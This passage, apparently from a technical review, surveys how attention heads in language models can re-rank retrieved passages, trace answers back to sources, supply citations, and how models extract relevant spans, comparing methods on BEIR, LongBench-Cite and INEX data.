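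| Head | Mass of gold passage | Mass of distractor | QR score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| b | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.86 |

The QR score is higher for head a, which gives the gold passage twice as much attention as head b does. But head a gives the distractor even more, so it would rank the distractor first. Head b would rank the gold passage first, and it has the higher contrastive score.

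Tran and colleagues averaged the score over 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, each with a gold passage and 49 distractors that a dense retriever had rated as similar to the question. They kept the top eight heads and called them CoRe heads. They also tried simpler ways of comparing the gold passage with distractors, including the ratio of attention on the gold passage to attention on the distractors. The ratio worked almost as well on Mistral but reduced the BEIR average of Qwen3-4B from 52.4 to 18.0. A head that gives distractors almost no attention can have a huge ratio even if it gives the gold passage very little.

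A head's score depends on the temperature. At 0.1, a head that gives the gold passage 0.01 more attention than a single distractor scores only 0.52. At 0.001 it scores almost exactly 1, so its average score is close to the share of questions on which it ranks the gold passage first. Tran and colleagues tuned the temperature on separate questions and chose 0.1 for Llama and Qwen and 0.001 for Mistral, where many heads attend strongly to both gold passages and distractors. At 0.1, Mistral's CoRe heads averaged 48.8 on BEIR, about the same as its QRHeads.

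### Removing heads and layers

If a model relies on these heads to find information, it should fail without them. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the top 32 QRHeads in Llama-3.1 8B, about 3% of all its heads, the model failed needle-in-a-haystack tests almost completely. Switching off the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though those heads had been identified using needle tests. The two sets have only eight heads in common. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes a similar dependence in models that process images and text, which need a small set of heads to carry attention from the question to the evidence in order to use that evidence.

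These experiments show that the model needs the heads, not that the passage with the most attention determined a particular answer.

Attention can also point to evidence that the model doesn't fully use. In *DySCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a long list of connections between points and asked it to follow a path. As the prompt grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy at each step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the QRHeads still ranked the correct connection in the top 5%, although the attention mass on it fell sharply. When Ye and colleagues increased every head's attention to the tokens that the QRHeads ranked highly, Qwen3-8B's scores on two long-context benchmarks rose by up to 25% in relative terms.

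Similarly, a small model can be nearly as good as a large one at finding evidence but much worse at using it. On LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, Zhang and colleagues used each model's QRHeads to select ten pieces of the conversation, then had the same model answer from them. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters found 86% of the relevant pieces and answered 49% of the questions correctly, while one with 70 billion found 88% and answered 63% correctly.

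The useful heads tend to lie in the middle layers. Seven of the eight CoRe heads in Llama-3.1 8B are in layers 13 and 14 of 32, and the other is in layer 8. The QRHeads of Qwen3-8B are in layers 17 to 20 of 36. Tran and colleagues removed the upper half of the layers from Llama and Mistral. Ranking quality stayed nearly the same, while memory use fell by about 40% and running time by about 20%. Llama's ranking quality was bound to hold, because all eight of its heads are in the lower half and lower layers receive no input from higher ones. The Mistral result is more informative, because the model lost one or two of its eight heads and still ranked about as well.

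### Agreement with annotators on BEIR

Tran and colleagues compared the three attention methods on 15 BEIR datasets. A small dense retriever supplied 40 passages per question, and its ranking had an average nDCG@10 of 49.1. The table gives the averages after re-ranking.

| Model | All heads (ICR) | QRHeads | CoRe heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 50.2 | 51.3 | 52.1 |
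| Qwen3-4B | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.4 |
| Granite-3.2 8B | 49.1 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

Choosing heads by contrast gave the best average for every model. It improved modestly on the first search, by 1.8 to 3.3 points, while with Mistral the other two methods ranked passages slightly worse than the first search did. The gain was smaller when Tran and colleagues started from a newer retriever, which averaged 55.4. Llama's CoRe heads raised that average to 56.0, while its QRHeads lowered it to 54.9 and ICR lowered it to 53.3.

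Each score also depends partly on the order of the passages in the prompt. Llama's ICR average was 50.2 in the first search's order but fell to 48.1 when Tran and colleagues shuffled the passages, which is below the first search's own average. Shuffling lowered the average for CoRe heads by only one point, from 52.1 to 51.1. Reversing the list, which Chen and colleagues had found helpful, also lowered ICR's average to 48.1. The best order may depend on the model, the dataset or the prompt.

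Other researchers did not always find CoRe heads best. In *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking*, Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) re-ranked 200 BM25 results per question on 11 BEIR datasets. With Llama-3.1 8B, CoRe heads averaged 47.5, behind ICR (48.5) and QRHeads (50.0). On BRIGHT, a benchmark in which relevant documents often share few words with the question, CoRe heads led with 19.5, against 18.1 for QRHeads and 16.2 for ICR. The longer shortlists and the different first search may explain some of the disagreement on BEIR, but nobody has isolated the cause.

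Tian and colleagues conclude that the best heads vary with the question. For each training question, they searched for the set of up to eight heads that ranked passages best, then trained a small network to predict a suitable set for new questions. This raised Llama's BEIR average to 50.5, only half a point above its average with a fixed set of QRHeads. A fixed set seems to provide most of the benefit of head selection, at least for this model.

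### Where attention ranks worse

Every attention method scored lower than the first search on Quora, one of the BEIR datasets, in every model in the table above. The task is to find questions that mean the same as a given question. For "When did the Eiffel Tower open to the public?", the right result might be "What year did the Eiffel Tower admit its first visitors?", and a distractor might be "When does the Eiffel Tower open in the morning?". The first search scored 86.7, CoRe heads between 80.1 and 85.2, ICR between 71.3 and 83.1, and QRHeads between 61.0 and 79.8.

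Part of the problem was the prompt's instruction to find information relevant to the query, which describes this task poorly. When Tran and colleagues instead instructed the models to find a question with the same meaning, CoRe heads scored 87.3 to 89.2 in the three models they retested, above the first search. ICR and QRHeads improved but stayed below it, with a best score of 83.2. The instruction thus changes what the heads attend to, so an attention ranking reflects relevance only as the prompt defines it.

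CoRe heads are also sensitive to the temperature on Quora. With Llama and the original prompt, their score fell from 82.3 to 74.5 when the temperature was 0.01 instead of 0.1, leaving them with about the same score as QRHeads. Llama's scores on most other datasets barely changed.

Like Quora, Climate-FEVER is an exception. Its task is to find evidence about claims on climate change. The first search scored 30.3, and no attention method scored above 24.5 in any of the four models. Tran and colleagues think a more specific prompt could help there too, but they don't report testing one.

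A stronger model can also write a better ranking than the one derived from its attention. The next table combines results from Zhang and colleagues with those from *HeadRank* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The two studies used different datasets and shortlists, so only comparisons within a row, or between models in the same study, are reliable.

| Study | Model | Written ranking | All heads (ICR) | QRHeads |
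|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 38.0 | 39.2 | 40.5 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 41.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 44.9 | 40.1 | 44.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.2 3B | 39.0 | 46.1 | 48.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 42.8 | 44.2 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 46.3 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| | Llama-3.1 70B | 51.9 | 47.1 | 50.1 |

Written rankings improve much faster with model size than QRHeads rankings do. Between the 3-billion and 70-billion Llama models, the written ranking gains 12.9 points and QRHeads gain 1.6. With the largest model, the written ranking scores 51.9 and QRHeads score 50.1. Small models often seem to locate relevant passages better than they can list them, and larger models mostly close that gap.

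The large model's advantage depends on sorting the list through repeated passes over small windows. When Llama-3.1 70B had to write a ranking of all 200 passages at once, it scored only 42.7. *Where Relevance Emerges* (2026) found that ranking by attention also beat written ranking when 100 passages shared one prompt, by 0.457 to 0.428, but this advantage did not carry over to windows of 20. Attention is therefore better suited to ranking a long list in a single pass.

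Every model whose attention these researchers measured has public weights, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. Tran and colleagues compared attention in small open models with rankings written by closed models. On six BEIR datasets, Qwen3-4B's CoRe heads averaged 45.8, close to GPT-4's written rankings at 46.0 and well above GPT-3.5's at 41.7. Current frontier models are far stronger than GPT-4. If the trend in the table continues, their written rankings would beat their attention, but no published comparison settles this.

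### Training heads to rank

Another option is to train a model so that its attention ranks passages well. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing*, trained Qwen3-4B this way and called the result QRRanker. They selected 16 QRHeads and trained the whole model so that those heads gave gold passages more attention than they gave the other passages on a 50-passage shortlist. They first rescaled each shortlist's scores to run from 0 to 8 to make prompts comparable.

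Training the heads raised average Recall@3 across four datasets from 50.3 to 56.6. Recall@3 also rose on datasets outside the training data, such as HotpotQA, where it went from 90.2 to 95.1. A pointwise re-ranker of the same size, trained on the same examples, averaged 51.6. The trained heads' lead may come partly from having the whole shortlist in the input.

Training can work with little data or very long lists of passages. Wang and colleagues observed that passages in the middle of a shortlist often get nearly identical attention scores, and used only 211 questions to train Qwen3-4B to separate them. Its average rose to 46.7, higher than both the QRHeads and the written ranking in the table above. *Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models* (2025) describes a version of Mistral 7B that saves computation by preventing passages from attending to one another. It is trained so that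 attention from the question favors relevant passages, and can rank about 500 passages within a second. Yan and colleagues' system, which reads attention from a reasoning trace, beat QRRanker by 3.1 points of nDCG@10.

Training also turns attention mass from a by-product of how the model processes the prompt into an output fitted to relevance labels, much like the classifier that chose supporting sentences in HotpotQA. Li and colleagues trained a version with heads from layers 17 to 24, few of which were among the original QRHeads. It reached a Recall@3 of 28.2 on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, against 28.9 for the standard version. Heads that had not stood out as retrieval heads could therefore learn to rank passages almost as well.

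## Tracing an answer back to its passages through attention

Attention-based re-ranking uses the attention that passages receive from the question, before the model writes anything. Each token of the answer also has attention weights over the passages. If the Paris passage received most of the attention while the model wrote "1889", it is natural to suppose that the date came from that passage. This is a claim about faithfulness, which researchers debated in 2019 using much simpler networks than today's.

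### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains an output, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output. They tested both predictions on small networks that classified texts, answered questions or judged whether one sentence follows from another. Most had a recurrent encoder, which processes the words one after another in both directions, and a single attention layer on top.

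To check whether attention agreed with other measures of a word's importance, they deleted each word in turn and recorded how much the output changed. They also computed gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's vector. Attention ranked the words quite differently from either measure. Kendall's τ between attention and the effect of deletion averaged 0.34 on movie reviews, 0.20 on questions about CNN news articles, and −0.01 on artificial stories in which the answer depends on two facts. Agreement with gradients on the CNN questions was much higher in networks that processed each word separately (0.50) than in recurrent networks (0.24). A recurrent encoder spreads information about a word into its neighbors' vectors, so the weight on one position also reflects the words around it.

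Jain and Wallace then replaced each network's attention weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. They often found very different weights that gave almost the same output. For one negative movie review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the replacement weights on "was", but the prediction was the same. But for hospital records of diabetic patients, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words are enough to determine the diagnosis.

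In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In networks that attended to whole sentences, zeroing the highest weight usually had a larger effect than zeroing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither changed the class. Serrano and Smith suspect that several sentences often carried the same signal, and that any one of them was enough for the prediction.

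They also removed items in order of attention until the predicted class changed, then did the same in order of gradients. In every network with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In networks without an encoder, which don't mix information between words, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the weak correlations but not the argument from replacement weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights inserted afterward may be ones no trained network would produce. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

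Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments covered only classification into two classes. On two news datasets, networks with equal weights on every word did almost as well as networks with learned attention (an F1 of 0.960 against 0.964 on one of them). Shuffling the weights on these datasets is a poor test of attention, since the networks hardly need it. On four other datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to make the same predictions as the first with different attention. They succeeded, although the new weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found.

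Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the weights were useful elsewhere by giving them to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On movie reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the second network. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter. They still advised against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

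The evidence for replacement weights is weaker on tasks closer to retrieval. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the trained second network to question answering and sentence inference, but the network failed to produce different attention on these tasks.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to current models. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides relied mainly on experiments, and those experiments used networks with one or two attention layers that chose from a short list of outputs. Current language models have many layers of heads and write free text. Serrano and Smith warned that attention with several heads might behave differently. The mixing problem probably carries over, because every transformer layer moves information between tokens. The method of removing the parts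 with high weights to see how the output changes probably carries over too.

### Measuring influence by removal

In an ablation test, researchers usually keep the answer fixed. They remove passages from the prompt, run the model on the shortened prompt followed by the original answer, and record the probability it assigns to that answer. Let $p(C)$ be this probability with the passages $C$ in the prompt. The leave-one-out score of passage $i$ is the drop in log-probability when only that passage is missing:

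$$\text{LOO}_i = \log p(C) - \log p(C \setminus \{i\})$$

Two related measures evaluate a chosen set of evidence $E$ instead of a single passage. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the model loses the chosen evidence, and sufficiency is the drop when it has nothing else:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(C) - p(C \setminus E), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(C) - p(E)$$

Good evidence has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

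Suppose the prompt contains the Paris passage, the bread passage and a near copy of the Paris passage from another website. The table gives invented probabilities for the answer "1889". The model partly learned the date in training, so the probability stays above zero even when all the passages are removed.

| Passages in the prompt, besides bread | Probability of "1889" | Drop in log-probability |
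|---|---|---|
| Paris and copy | 0.95 | – |
| Copy only | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Paris only | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 1.56 |

The Paris passage and its copy each have a leave-one-out score of 0.01, about the same as an irrelevant passage, though together they account for most of the model's confidence. Counting only the Paris passage as evidence gives a comprehensiveness of 0.01 and a sufficiency of about 0.01, which means the passage is enough for the answer but not necessary. Counting both passages gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75.

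Retrieved passages often repeat each other, which can make it hard to trace an answer to one of them. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a procedure for building test questions that masks each part of a document page, picks the part whose masking makes the answer least likely, and discards ambiguous cases. The procedure kept 68% of questions whose answer appeared once on the page, but only 37% of those whose answer had a copy. The second figure is rough because only 30 questions had answers with copies.

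A Shapley value avoids the near-zero scores by averaging a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could be added. In the example, the Paris passage raises the log-probability by 1.55 if it comes before its copy and by 0.01 if it comes after, so it and the copy each get a value of 0.78. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of passages, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the calculation is feasible only for a few documents.

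*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation by changing what it measures. A language model scores how well each source supports each key point of the answer, and a group of sources counts only as much as its best source on that point. If the Paris passage scores 1.0 and a vaguer copy 0.6, the Paris passage receives 0.7 of the credit and the copy 0.3. This is a reasonable way to share credit between publishers, but it doesn't show which sources the model used.

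Researchers also need a way to compare attribution methods with one another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures in their work on ContextCite. The top-$k$ drop removes the $k$ sources with the highest scores, $T_k$, all at once:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(C) - \log p(C \setminus T_k)$$

A larger drop means that the method found more influential sources. No method can beat leave-one-out at $k = 1$, because leave-one-out directly measures the drop from removing each source, but it can fail at $k = 2$. If removing the Las Vegas passage caused a drop of 0.02, leave-one-out would rank it above both the Paris passage and its copy, and removing the top two passages would leave either the Paris passage or its copy in the prompt.

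The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests all the scores instead of only the highest ones. Researchers draw random subsets of the sources, $C_1$ to $C_n$, and add up the scores $s_i$ of the sources in each subset as a prediction. They then compare the predictions with the actual probabilities:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left(\left\{p(C_j)\right\}_{j=1}^{n}, \; \left\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in C_j} s_i\right\}_{j=1}^{n}\right)$$

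Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, so the LDS is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order, even if the predicted values are wrong.

### Learning which heads to trust

ContextCite uses random ablations both to compute and to test its scores. For each answer, it builds a few dozen prompts in which each context sentence has an even chance of being left out. It records the answer's log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, for each prompt and fits a linear model that predicts them from the sentences present. A sentence's score is its weight in this linear model. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

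Random ablation would give both copies in the Eiffel Tower example a clearly positive score, because a quarter of the prompts lack both. But a linear model also predicts that removing both copies has twice the effect of removing one, when removing one has almost no effect. A linear model fits better when sentences contribute separately, as the two important ones in the Antarctica example did.

The drawback is that every new answer needs its own ablations. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed a method, AT2, that needs them only during training. It scores a source by its attention mass in every head, multiplied by a learned weight for that head:

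$$s_i = \sum_h \theta_h \, m_i^{(h)}$$

Here $m_i^{(h)}$ is the attention mass that source $i$ receives in head $h$, averaged over the tokens of the answer instead of the question. The weights $\theta_h$ start out equal, so AT2 begins as a plain average over heads. Training then adjusts the weights so that the scores predict the effects of random ablations as well as possible across many answers.

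The table shows how this can change a result, using two invented heads with learned weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Passage | Head a | Head b | Plain average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Las Vegas | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Bread | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Head b gives most of its attention to the Las Vegas passage, but in training its attention was a weak indicator of which sources mattered. Head b's low weight moves the Paris passage into first place.

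Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry tested AT2 on Llama-3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, using news summaries and three question-answering datasets. They measured the top-5 drop and the LDS, using both single tokens and whole sentences as sources. The table summarizes each method's results and the computation it requires. A forward pass is one run of the model over a prompt and its answer.

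| Method | Cost of training | Cost per new answer | Result on both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | None | Similar to AT2 | Below AT2, and poor for Phi-3.5-mini |
| Gradients | None | At least one backward pass | Below AT2 |
| ContextCite's method | None | 32 to 256 forward passes | About the same as AT2 |
| AT2 | About 64,000 forward passes | Less than half a forward pass | – |

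After roughly 2,000 answers, AT2 takes less total compute, including training, than running 32 ablations per answer. Training on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as training on the task itself, so one set of weights per model may be enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 successfully to trace a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers back to its own reasoning trace.

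Plain averaging of attention can fail. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini correctly answered that a football player's shortest field goal was 21 yards. AT2 and 256 ablations both gave high scores to words about that player's field goals, but average attention scored a seemingly arbitrary token highest. In the ContextCite experiments, averaging worked nearly as well as ablation for some models, so its quality depends heavily on the model.

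Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to select passages for 4,000 HotpotQA questions, keeping only those with the highest AT2 scores and having the model answer again. The answers improved more than when they selected passages by average attention or by 32 ablations.

These results partly answer the 2019 objection by showing that attention weights can predict the effect of removing a source, provided a method first learns which heads to rely on. But both measures test how well a method predicts ablations, which is what AT2 is trained to do. AT2 also adds up its scores linearly, as ContextCite does, so it can't represent a case where the evidence appears twice and either copy is enough to support the answer.

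### Agreement with human attributions

Ablation tests don't show whether people would choose the same passages. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared their method, MIRAGE, with human annotations. MIRAGE uses gradients instead of attention and works in two steps:

1. It compares the model's predictions for each answer token with and without the retrieved documents. Tokens whose predictions change a lot count as context-sensitive.
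2. For each of these tokens, it finds the token that the model would have preferred without the documents. It then computes which document tokens most affect the difference in probability between the two, and cites the documents that contain them.

If the model would write "1887" without documents and "1889" with them, MIRAGE searches for the words that make "1889" more likely relative to "1887", which would probably be in the Paris passage. If the model would write "1889" even without documents, the first step may filter out that token and leave the answer without a citation.

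The test compared MIRAGE with an 11-billion-parameter entailment model on XOR-AttriQA, a set of short questions and answers in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. Annotators had marked whether each retrieved document supported the answer.

| Method | Average agreement with annotators | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, original languages | 68.0% | 33.8–86.5% |
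| Entailment model, after translation into English | 84.2% | 81.7–90.5% |
| MIRAGE, no annotated examples | 83.4% | 80.1–89.2% |
| MIRAGE, threshold set on 142 annotated examples | 86.7% | 83.0–91.4% |

MIRAGE matched the entailment model without needing translation. The scores are raw percentages with no correction for chance, so they look higher than the κ values for human annotators. The sample is also selective, because Qi and colleagues needed the model to reproduce the answer that people had judged, and it did so for only 1,144 of the 4,720 test examples.

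Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, returned to using attention weights. For each answer token, they average the attention over all heads in one middle layer and keep the two prompt tokens with the highest weights. They then attribute a stretch of the answer to the passage with the largest total over that stretch.

When a model that writes from left to right produces "one" in "The company earned one million dollars in 2012", it hasn't yet written "million dollars" or "2012", so the attention at "one" may miss the right passage. Ding and colleagues therefore use a dependency parser, a program that works out the grammatical links between words, to find the verb that governs the word. They then add the attention from the other words attached to that verb, so the resulting score describes the whole statement more than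 the single word.

They tested the method on QuoteSum and VERI-GRAN, two datasets in which annotators marked the source of each stretch of an answer. To test faithfulness, they had models write their own answers, removed the passage that each method chose, and measured the drop in log-probability. The table gives the results for Qwen2 7B and the time per stretch of text on QuoteSum.

| Method | Agreement, QuoteSum | Agreement, VERI-GRAN | Drop, QuoteSum | Drop, VERI-GRAN | Time |
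|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | – | – | 0.81 | 0.13 | – |
| Gradients, as in MIRAGE | 71.3% | 64.5% | 5.70 | 3.47 | 2,922 ms |
| Similarity of internal vectors | 80.4% | 67.1% | 5.85 | 3.47 | 85 ms |
| Attention | 79.4% | 70.9% | 4.08 | 2.39 | 23 ms |
| Attention with parsing | 93.3% | 84.6% | 6.17 | 3.48 | 54 ms |
| Most influential passage | – | – | 6.41 | 4.03 | – |

Without parsing, attention agreed with annotators better than gradients did, but ablating the passages it chose affected the answer less. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because agreement was measured on answers supplied with the datasets and ablation on the model's own answers. Parsing improved attention on both measures, and on QuoteSum it brought the effect of ablation close to the largest possible.

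Attention from a different model worked just as well. When Ding and colleagues used Llama 2's attention to find the sources of Qwen2's answers on QuoteSum, the drop was 6.18, compared with 6.17 for Qwen2's own attention. They present this as an advantage because it allows attribution for closed models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. The result also suggests that the scores mostly reflect how well a passage matches the answer, which any competent model can detect, rather than how a particular model produced the answer.

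In these tests, the passage that matches the answer is usually also the one that influenced it. The marked stretches in both datasets are copied from the documents, and the faithfulness test covered only words that the model would have predicted less confidently without the documents. Paraphrased answers and answers from the model's memory would be a harder test.

### Citations from a single head

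Attention can also replace the citations that a model writes. *Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous manuscript from 2026, describes a system that lets the model answer normally and takes the citations from one attention head. To choose the head, the system matches clauses in sample answers to source sentences by meaning. A head scores well if its strongest attention falls in the matching sentence, and loses points if it concentrates on one sentence when no sentence matches. This resembles the search for retrieval heads, but it doesn't require the model to copy words.

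Attention weights always add up to 1, so the system also needs a rule for when not to cite. It scores each source sentence by summing the head's attention over that sentence and subtracting a measure of how evenly the attention is spread across all the source sentences. This measure runs from 0, when one sentence gets all the attention, to 1, when every sentence gets an equal share. With four source sentences and shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the sentence with the largest share scores 0.43. With equal shares, every sentence scores −0.75, which is below the threshold of −0.7, so the clause gets no citation.

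The test was LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of English and Chinese questions about long documents. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement. The table gives the average citation F1.

| Model | Citations the model wrote | Sentences matched by meaning | One attention head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 65.8 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 19.7 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9 | 67.5 | 85.3 |
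| LongCite-8B, trained to cite | 72.0 | – | 86.4 |

Even for a model trained to write citations, its attention gave better citations than the ones it wrote. Averaging the ten best heads instead of using one lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score to 81.2. Its weakest result, 67.9, was on HotpotQA's multi-passage questions.

The manuscript presents these citations as faithful, but its experiments measure whether the cited sentences support the answer. The system chooses the attention head by similarity of meaning, and GPT-4o then judges whether the sentences fit. No ablation checks whether they influenced the answer. The limitations section also discusses the merging of separately trained model components, an unrelated subject, and this mistake is a reason to wait for a replication.

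Other researchers use attention to decide which documents the model should receive before it answers. Jin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Weights as an Indicator*, studied how attention weights vary with a document's quality and position, the type of token and the way of adding up the weights. They then used attention to rank, place and filter documents, which improved on earlier methods without training.

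Attention may also help detect that none of the documents is useful. *AttnComp* (2025) measured attention on the first token of the prompt, which often receives surplus weight when other tokens aren't relevant. In 16 heads of Llama-3.1 8B, this attention was higher when the documents were random Wikipedia passages than when a search had found them. It was similar for the top 20 search results and those ranked 81 to 100, so it separates unrelated documents from related ones better than it separates gold passages from distractors.

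## Extracts that models highlight as their reasons

Anyone who can prompt a model can ask it for an extract, with an instruction such as "Copy out the parts of this passage that answer the question." Reading attention weights, by contrast, requires access to the model's internals. For the Paris passage, a good extract would be "admitted its first visitors in May 1889". As with attention, people might have chosen different text, and the chosen text may not have influenced the model's judgment. Using an extract also requires first finding it in the source.

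### Locating an extract in the source text

A language model writes new text, which has no built-in link to positions in its input. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, sort the workarounds into three families:

- **Tagging:** the model copies the whole passage and puts markers around the chosen words.
- **Indexing:** the model gives the positions where the extract starts and ends, such as characters 38 to 76 of the Paris passage.
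- **Matching:** the model writes out only the chosen words, and a program searches for them in the passage.

Tagging and matching depend on exact copying, but models tend to correct typos, capital letters and even factual errors as they copy. In one test sentence, Llama-3.3 70B changed "Saint - Gaudens" to "Saint-Gaudens", which an exact search of the original would miss. Indexing is even less reliable, because models process tokens and have no direct count of characters. When marking names of people, places and organizations, the same model reached an F1 of 82.8 out of 100 by tagging and 27.7 by indexing. Inserting position numbers into the text raised the indexing score to 70.0.

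Matching also fails when the same words occur several times, because the words alone don't identify which occurrence the model meant. On an artificial task with many repeated words, asking Llama for the number of the occurrence raised its score from 48.5 to 86.5.

Constrained decoding prevents copying errors by blocking any token that would depart from the source. Semin and colleagues used it for matching, and Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, used it for tagging. Without the constraint, 34.6% of the tagged copies differed from the original text. When models instead quoted a few words to show where each extract was, 8.5% of the quotations did not occur in the input. On LegalQAEval, a set of questions about legal passages and the closest of the six datasets to passage retrieval, 22.4% of the quotations did not occur in the input. With the constraint, all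 but 0.022% of 255,312 outputs reproduced the input exactly. The method requires control over the choice of each token, so it doesn't work with chat services that return only finished text.

The constraint guarantees that an extract comes from the passage, but it doesn't help the model choose the right words. On LegalQAEval, the tagged extracts averaged 138 characters, compared with 63 for the annotated answers. Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model, reached an F1 of only 55.5, partly because half the questions have no answer in their passage, so any extract for them counts as an error.

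### Highlighting relevant text in INEX articles

Saha and colleagues gave models the same task as the human assessors at INEX, who had highlighted the relevant text in Wikipedia articles. The study used 120 queries from 2009 and 2010 and all 10,329 articles in which an assessor had highlighted something. Each prompt contained an instruction, six examples and a new article from which the model had to extract the relevant text. Each example included a query, a description of what the searcher wanted, an article and the text that the assessor had highlighted.

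In one example, the searcher is preparing a presentation about the Nobel Prize, and the article describes the Nobel Peace Center in Oslo. The expected extract runs from the first sentence to the heading "External links". Because such an example may itself encourage long extracts, Saha and colleagues tried three sets of examples, with very short, medium and longer articles.

To locate the output in the article, the researchers used the longest common subsequence, the longest series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For GPT-4.1-mini on the 2009 articles, 70% of outputs had fewer than 10 unmatched characters, and 89% had fewer than 100. Saha and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing was not a significant problem. But allowing gaps makes the test lenient, since a long article contains the letters of almost any short sentence in the right order. Some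 paraphrases could therefore pass as copies.

The table gives the results for 2009, averaged over all articles.

| Articles in the examples | Llama-3.1 8B: precision | Recall | F1 | GPT-4.1-mini: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Medium | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Longer | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

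On the 2010 articles, the best F1 was 0.58 for Llama and 0.67 for GPT-4.1-mini. These values are somewhat inflated because they combine mean precision with mean recall, which gives a higher result than averaging the F1 of each article. When F1 is averaged with equal weight for each query, the best scores for 2009 are 0.52 and 0.64, respectively.

A model can get a respectable F1 on this task by highlighting everything. In earlier INEX data, Piwowarski and colleagues found that assessors highlighted on average 32% of a relevant article. If the share was similar here, highlighting every article in full would give a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.48, which is not far below Llama's.

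Human agreement is also modest. The F1 of about 0.47 between two INEX assessors includes articles that only one of them accepted. Since they agreed on 57% of articles, their F1 on the articles both accepted was probably between 0.6 and 0.7. By that estimate, the models agree with an assessor about as well as a second assessor would. Saha and colleagues conclude that models cannot replace human assessors, but they also note that little information on agreement exists for these collections.

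Llama's high recall came largely from highlighting too much. When given the longer examples, it highlighted more than half of the article in 81% of cases for 2009 and 70% for 2010. GPT-4.1-mini was more selective, and the length of its extracts depended on the examples. It highlighted more than the assessors in 72% of the 2010 articles when given the longer examples, and less in 51% of the 2009 articles when given the very short ones.

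Both models' precision tended to be lower when only a small part of a long article was relevant, and it was also lower when the relevant text was scattered. Assessors had highlighted one continuous stretch in about 69% of the 2009 articles and several in the rest. Llama's precision was 0.55 for articles with one stretch and 0.47 for those with several, and GPT-4.1-mini's was 0.62 and 0.50.

Saha and colleagues then collected the articles on which neither model had ever exceeded a precision of 0.2 and gave them to GPT-4o-mini. On the 2009 articles, GPT-4o-mini averaged a precision of 0.19 to 0.25, compared with about 0.07 for GPT-4.1-mini. They attribute the improvement to stronger reasoning. But they chose these articles because the first two models had failed on them, so almost any third model would look better.

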